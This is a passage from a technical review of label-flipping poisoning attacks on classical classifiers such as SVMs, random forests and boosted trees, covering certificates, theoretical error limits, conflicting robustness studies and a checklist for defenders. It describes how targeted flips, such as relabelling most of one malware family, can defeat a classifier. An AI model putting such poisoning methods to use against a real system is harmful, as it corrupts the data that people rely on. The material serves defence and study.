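A collective certificate removes this last cause by finding the largest number of test predictions that a single set of flips can change. When Sabanayagam and colleagues let an attacker flip 20% of the labels on one citation dataset, their separate certificates could not guarantee that any prediction would stay the same, for any graph network they compared. The collective certificate guaranteed that more than 40% of each network's predictions would not change. If a collective certificate is exact, any remaining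 gap comes from the attack.

The attack's lower limit on the worst-case error and the certificate's upper limit have to apply to the same system. An attack on an SVM with C = 64 and a certificate for one with C = 0.02 don't bracket the worst case for either. If the defender retunes C after the flips, the limits bracket the worst case only if the certificate's proof allows for retuning. The attacker may tune the flips on the test emails, because the limits concern the worst case on exactly those emails. To apply the limits to future mail, the experimenter must use flips chosen on other data and allow for sampling error in both limits.

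The small-C SVM is a convenient place to start because its weights don't depend on the labels, so the attacker can calculate how each flip changes every test score without retraining. A greedy search over thousands of examples then takes little compute, and sorting the effects of the flips gives the certificates.

The same reasoning applies to a single prediction. If a certificate covers 200 flips and an attack succeeds with 650, the smallest successful attack needs between 201 and 650 flips.

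### Limits from learning theory

Learning theory gives two lower limits on the error that any learner can guarantee when an adversary controls a share η of the training examples. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li show that no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1−η). In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (2002), Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz give a higher limit, 2η, for a stronger adversary. When η is 10%, the limits are 11.1% and 20%.

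Xiao and colleagues describe the first limit as one for stochastic noise, which is misleading. In Kearns and Li's model, the adversary controls randomly chosen examples but can replace each with any other example, changing its features as well as its label. Suppose that one kind of email makes up a share $p$ of all mail, and that the learner can tell whether it is spam only from its labels in the training data. Genuine examples of it make up $(1-\eta)p$ of the training data. If the adversary replaces every example it controls with a copy of this email carrying the opposite label, those copies make up a share $\eta$. When the two shares are equal, $(1-\eta)p=\eta$, so $p=\eta/(1-\eta)$. The training data then look the same whether or not the email is spam, and the learner may misclassify all of it.

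In the model of Bshouty and colleagues, the adversary sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to corrupt. If a kind of email makes up a fraction p of all mail, flipping half its labels corrupts p/2 of the training data. An attacker with a budget of η can therefore hide a kind that makes up 2η of all mail. Because this attack only flips labels, 2η is the relevant limit for an attacker who can choose any labels within a budget. The attack on a single spam campaign works the same way on a small scale.

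The first limit doesn't apply to label flips. If the examples are picked at random and the adversary can change only their labels, a fraction of about η of the labels on each kind of email can be false. As long as η is below one half, most of the labels on each kind stay correct, and a learner with enough data can recover the correct labels. The same is true of an attacker who can change only a random minority of the labels.

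Both limits are for the hardest distributions, on which no learner can do better. Other datasets can be less vulnerable. TabPFN-2.5, for example, still made few errors on CIC-IDS2017 after 20% of the training labels were flipped.

The limits also do not cap the damage to a particular classifier. Bshouty and colleagues prove that, with enough data, some learner can get its error close to 2η if one of the rules it considers is perfect. The learner picks the rule that contradicts the fewest training labels. The perfect rule contradicts at most a share η of them, so the chosen rule does too, and the two can disagree on at most 2η of the training examples. An SVM minimises hinge loss instead and has no such guarantee. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on real data, flipping 20% of the labels pushed the error of SVMs close to 50%, well above 2η, which is 40% in this case.

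## Why studies disagree about which classifiers are robust

A defender who can't get a useful certificate might still limit the damage by choosing a classifier that tolerates false labels. Two recent experiments with random flips support opposite choices. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer found that a random forest was more stable than the two linear classifiers they tested, which lost more accuracy. Bhargava and Stamp called the random forest the least robust classifier they tested, while their SVM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were false.

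### Two experiments with opposite results

| | Khan and Abusaqer | Bhargava and Stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Data | MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Windows malware from Malicia |
| Size | 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each | 8,054 files, split not given |
| Classes | Ten, about equal | Seven, with 53 to 4,360 files |
| Features | 784 pixels | Weighted frequencies of processor instructions |
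| Flips | 5%, 10% and 20% of all labels, each to a random wrong class | 10% to 100% of each class, new label not specified |
| Tuning | None reported | None reported |
| Repeats | One random seed | Not reported |

Khan and Abusaqer's classifiers lost this much accuracy, in percentage points:

| Classifier | MNIST, no flips | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% | Fashion-MNIST, no flips | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% |
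|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The forest's losses are about the size of the sampling error. With 2,000 test images, the standard error is 0.5 points at 94.75% accuracy and 0.8 points at 84.55%. A paired comparison would be more precise, but might not change the conclusion. If flipping 20% of the MNIST labels made the forest get 35 more digits wrong and correct 20 others, its loss of 0.75 points, the largest of the six, would have a standard error of 0.37 and so be about two standard errors from zero. All six losses are positive, which suggests a small real effect. But the three losses on each dataset are measured against the same clean forest, so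 an unusually good clean run would produce the same pattern.

Most of the linear classifiers' losses are too large to be due to chance. The forest probably did tolerate these flips better, although the experiment can't show whether flipping 20% of the labels hurt it more than flipping 5%. Khan and Abusaqer caution that this result doesn't mean random forests are robust to poisoning in general.

Bhargava and Stamp tested ten classifiers and reported the results as graphs. Without flips, the forest was about 98% accurate and the SVM about 96%. The forest's accuracy then fell almost in a straight line until about 60% of the labels were flipped. The SVM lost little accuracy up to 70%, then collapsed. A multilayer perceptron did slightly better than the SVM at every flip rate.

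Their paper's introduction describes flipping labels in the test set, while its method section describes flipping them in the training data. The SVM's results fit only the method section's description. If 60% of the test labels had been false, a classifier with a true accuracy of 96% would have scored about 40%, so the mistake is probably in the introduction. The discrepancy still matters for interpreting the forest's results, which declined in a straight line, because false test labels would produce the same decline.

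### Why random flips can do so little

The SVM's flat curve looks remarkable, but random flips leave a lot of information in the labels. Take two classes, a classifier with true error E, and a fraction η of labels flipped at random. The classifier disagrees with a label if it is right and the label is false, or if it is wrong and the label is correct. Its error on the noisy labels therefore follows the formula already used for false test labels:

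$$(1-E)\,\eta+E\,(1-\eta)=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,E .$$

If η is below 50%, 1 − 2η is positive, so the classifier with the lowest true error also has the lowest noisy error. With unlimited data, a learner that minimizes the number of disagreements with the labels would choose the same classifier from noisy labels as from clean ones.

With more classes, the labels can be even worse. Suppose there are K classes and each flipped label is equally likely to become any of the K − 1 wrong ones. If a case truly belongs to class k with probability $p_k$, its noisy label is k with probability

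$$\tilde p_k=\frac{\eta}{K-1}+\Bigl(1-\frac{K\eta}{K-1}\Bigr)p_k .$$

The factor in brackets is positive when η is below (K − 1)/K, so the most probable class stays the most probable and the best classifier stays the same. This limit is 50% for two classes, about 86% for seven and 90% for ten.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove that this even spreading of flips is the only kind that protects the best classifier on every dataset. They also predict performance to drop suddenly at the limit. In their simulations, logistic regression broke down at 50% flips on two classes, and a small neural network at 90% on the ten MNIST digits. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves the same limit for a family of training objectives.

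For seven well-separated classes, the numbers are as follows. The last column is the factor by which the training set must grow to keep the same accuracy, if error shrinks with the amount of data as it does in Zhu and colleagues' bounds:

| Labels flipped | Share with the true label | Share with each wrong label | Training data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 80% | 3.3% | 1.7 times |
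| 60% | 40% | 10% | 11 times |
| 70% | 30% | 11.7% | 30 times |
| 80% | 20% | 13.3% | 225 times |
| 90% | 10% | 15% | No amount is enough |

If Bhargava and Stamp spread their flips evenly, a classifier with enough data should lose little accuracy until 60% or 70% of the labels are flipped, and then fail quickly. Their SVM did this, but their random forest's accuracy fell steadily, which needs explaining.

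### What weakens the protection

The argument assumes unlimited data. With two classes and 40% flips, classifiers with true errors of 5% and 15% have errors of 41% and 43% when measured against the flipped labels. The gap shrinks from ten points to two, so the worse classifier may look better on a small training set. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of labels flipped, and is nine times as large at 40% flips as at 20%. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2016) reports about this ratio on a synthetic checkerboard, where a decision tree reached 95% accuracy with 400 examples at 20% flips and needed 4,000 at 40%. *TabPFN* (2025) reports that a pretrained model for tables nearly matched the best possible classifier at 30% flips once it had at least 5,000 examples.

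Flexible models have a different problem, because they can fit individual false labels. In the extreme case, a classifier copies the label of the most similar training example. If 20% of the labels are false, it copies a false one about 20% of the time, however much data it has. Its accuracy falls linearly as the share of false labels rises, much as the accuracy of Bhargava and Stamp's forest did.

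A decision tree is sensitive to flipped labels when its leaves are small. The leaves are the final groups into which the tree sorts the training examples, and each predicts its majority label. With two classes and 30% of labels flipped, in a region where all the true labels are the same, a leaf of one example is wrong 30% of the time, a leaf of five 16% of the time, and a leaf of 50 less than 0.3% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues found that trees with small leaves weren't robust even with 20,000 training examples, while leaves of at least 50 were enough to make trees robust to 30% flips. *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* (2023) also found that stopping a tree's growth early makes it more robust.

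An SVM loses the protection in another way, because it minimises hinge loss and doesn't count mistakes. Let s be an example's score multiplied by its true label, so that s is positive when the SVM is right. The two possible labels cost

$$\max(0,1-s)+\max(0,1+s)=\begin{cases}2 & \text{if } |s|\le 1,\\ 1+|s| & \text{if } |s|>1.\end{cases}$$

When all scores are between −1 and 1, an example's hinge losses under the two possible labels add up to 2. If each label is flipped with probability η < 1/2, the expected hinge loss is then 2η plus (1 − 2η) times the clean loss, so the best classifier stays the same. Outside that range, a false label on an easy example adds more loss the further the example is from the boundary. The SVM can reduce this loss by moving the boundary to a worse position.

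*Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) gives an example with three points on a line, harmless ones at 5 and 10 and a malicious one at 11. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, any linear classifier that gets all three points right has an average hinge loss of at least 0.84. A linear classifier that outputs −1 at 5 and +1 at 11 has a loss of 0.82, but its boundary is at 8, so it misclassifies the point at 10. More data wouldn't help, because these losses are averages over all possible flips.

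Theorists have disagreed about how much false labels harm SVMs. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) reports that methods based on some other losses tolerate false labels much better than SVMs do. Cannings and colleagues dispute the claim that SVMs do badly, and prove that randomly flipping fewer than 50% of the labels doesn't stop an SVM from approaching the best possible error.

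The two sides largely describe different SVMs, and an SVM's robustness depends on its kernel and its regularisation parameter C. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, explain that on data built for the purpose, any amount of random flipping, however small, can leave a linear classifier trained with hinge loss no better than guessing. A kernel that can draw any boundary removes the problem, given enough data. Strong regularisation, which for an SVM means a small C, also removes it by keeping the scores small.

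### Which differences explain the disagreement

The number of classes probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Going from ten classes to seven lowers the limit from 90% to 86% for every classifier, and Khan and Abusaqer never flipped more than 20% of the labels.

Class imbalance should have made Bhargava and Stamp's SVM look worse. Ghosh and colleagues tested a linear SVM on two perfectly separable classes, one with 90% of the examples. At 20% flips, its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 90.0%, the same as always choosing the larger class. This happens because the SVM minimizes hinge loss. Giving every example a score of +1, which assigns it to the larger class, produces an average loss of 0.52, while the best-sloped line through the true boundary produces 0.60. A random forest stayed above 99.8% accuracy even at 40% flips.

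Class imbalance can also hide the damage from flipped labels. The four smallest families in the Malicia data together contain 253 files, or 3.1% of the total, so a classifier could miss all four and still be almost 97% accurate. If 60% of the labels were flipped and spread evenly across the families, about 820 files would be labelled Harebot, the smallest family, but only 21 of them would belong to it. Bhargava and Stamp plot precision and recall as well as accuracy, but give no figures for individual families. The SVM may therefore have stopped recognising the rare families long before its accuracy fell.

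Differences in the flip rule could change the budgets, because a program that draws the new label from all the classes sometimes draws the true one. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) shows that redrawing a share p of the labels from C classes makes only (C − 1)p/C of all labels false. With seven classes, redrawing 70% of the labels falsifies 60%. This would stretch Bhargava and Stamp's curves sideways, but all by the same factor, so it couldn't reverse a ranking.

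Using a single seed makes small differences unreliable, but it is unlikely to make a flat curve look steep at every budget. It is a bigger problem when a study tests few budgets, because one unusual run can then determine the ranking.

That leaves features and settings, which together are the most plausible explanation. Khan and Abusaqer's SVM was linear, while Bhargava and Stamp don't state their kernel or C, so the two SVMs may not be comparable. Khan and Abusaqer also standardised the pixels, dividing each by its standard deviation. A pixel near the edge that is lit in only one image in a thousand then gets a value of about 32 in that image, and a linear classifier can use it to fit that one image's label. Their SVM was six percentage points less accurate than logistic regression on clean MNIST, although both have linear decision boundaries. This suggests that the SVM overfitted even the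 clean labels, and a smaller C might have helped.

Zhu and colleagues show how much a classifier's robustness can depend on its features. On small photographs, a large neural network trained from scratch lost accuracy steadily as they flipped more labels. A linear classifier lost little accuracy when they trained it on features from a network that had never seen the false labels. It still reached 95.7% accuracy when real mistakes by human labellers made 40% of the labels wrong. They chose its settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels.

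Features may also explain the two forests. If each of N trees makes errors with variance σ² and any two trees have correlation c, the variance of their average is

$$c\,\sigma^2+\frac{1-c}{N}\,\sigma^2 .$$

With 100 trees, voting removes 99% of the variance if the trees are uncorrelated but only about half of it if their correlation c is 0.5. Images have hundreds of useful pixels, so different trees can rely on different ones. If a few instructions identify most malware families, the trees may make the same splits and repeat the same false labels. Neither paper measures the correlation, so this is a guess that a new experiment could test.

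The results for boosting also suggest that settings affect robustness. Bhargava and Stamp tested three programs for gradient-boosted trees: GBM, XGBoost and LightGBM. All three were about 98% accurate on clean labels, but GBM was nearly as robust as the multilayer perceptron, while the other two did little better than the forest. If Bhargava and Stamp used the usual Python packages with default settings, GBM's trees had at most three levels and XGBoost's had up to six, so XGBoost could fit false labels more closely.

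The ranking also changed between two studies by the same researchers. *Robustness of Learning Models to Label Flipping Attacks* (Bhargava, 2024), a master's project supervised by Stamp, concluded that traditional and boosting models were more robust than deep learning. A year later, Bhargava and Stamp ranked the multilayer perceptron, which they count as deep learning, as the most robust.

### Why chosen flips escape the protection

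Random flips are harmless only while the true label remains the most common one for each kind of case. As with the spam campaign, an attacker can break this condition with far fewer flips by concentrating them. In the Malicia data, 4,360 of the 8,054 files belong to the Winwebsec family. If an attacker relabels 51% of these files as Zbot, an ideal learner that can recognise Winwebsec will classify every Winwebsec file as Zbot. This flips 28% of all labels and causes an error of 54%. Flipping 60% of all labels at random, spread evenly over the wrong classes, would cause an ideal learner no error.

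No choice of classifier can fully correct this. Suppose there are K classes and the flips change which label is most common for a share ε of new cases. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method trained only on the noisy labels can guarantee an extra error below (K − 1)ε/K, even with unlimited data. Honest mistakes seem much less concentrated. For the photographs with 40% wrong labels, Zhu and colleagues estimate that people's mistakes changed which label was most common for at most about 4% of the images.

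A ranking under random flips therefore mostly reflects how well classifiers average out scattered errors. In Pontes and colleagues' Android experiments, the SVM was by far the most robust classifier under random flips, but it was no better than the others when the attacker chose which labels to flip.

### When a published ranking carries over

Before relying on a ranking, a defender can check it against their own situation:

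1. The flips should follow the same rule. A ranking under evenly spread flips applies to scattered mistakes and doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses labels or flips only one class. A study that tests both is more useful. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025), for example, tests boosting methods on 11 datasets with random flips and with flips of the examples that are easiest to classify.
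2. The budgets should be comparable after conversion. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that its pretrained model tends to lose less accuracy than tree-based methods when up to 50% of the training labels are replaced at random. The datasets have two classes, so at most about 25% of the labels are false. With two classes, 25% flips halve the gap between good and bad classifiers, while the same share with ten classes shrinks it by only 28%.
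3. The classifier should have the same settings, not just the same name. For an SVM these are the kernel and C, for a forest the leaf size, and for boosting the depth of the trees. If the paper doesn't give them, or the defender will tune on tainted labels and the paper's authors didn't, the ranking may not hold.
4. The features and the amount of data should be similar. Training examples per feature are a rough guide. A ranking from 8,000 images with 784 pixels is weak evidence about a filter with a million emails and 50 features.
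5. The paper should report the errors that matter to the defender. If the classes are unequal, this means error rates for each class.
6. The difference should exceed the variation between seeds, training sets and draws of flips. A difference of half a point from one run on 2,000 test cases is too small to rank anything.
7. The more robust classifier should also have the lower error at the expected budget. Bhargava and Stamp's forest started about two points ahead of their SVM, so it could lose more accuracy and still be the better choice if only a few labels are false.

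A ranking that fails the first check shouldn't guide the choice of a classifier against an attacker, but one that fails only a later check can still suggest which classifiers to include in a new test. That test can be small, since three classifiers, three budgets and ten random draws take 90 training runs on the defender's own data. The defender can then attack each classifier with flips chosen against that classifier.
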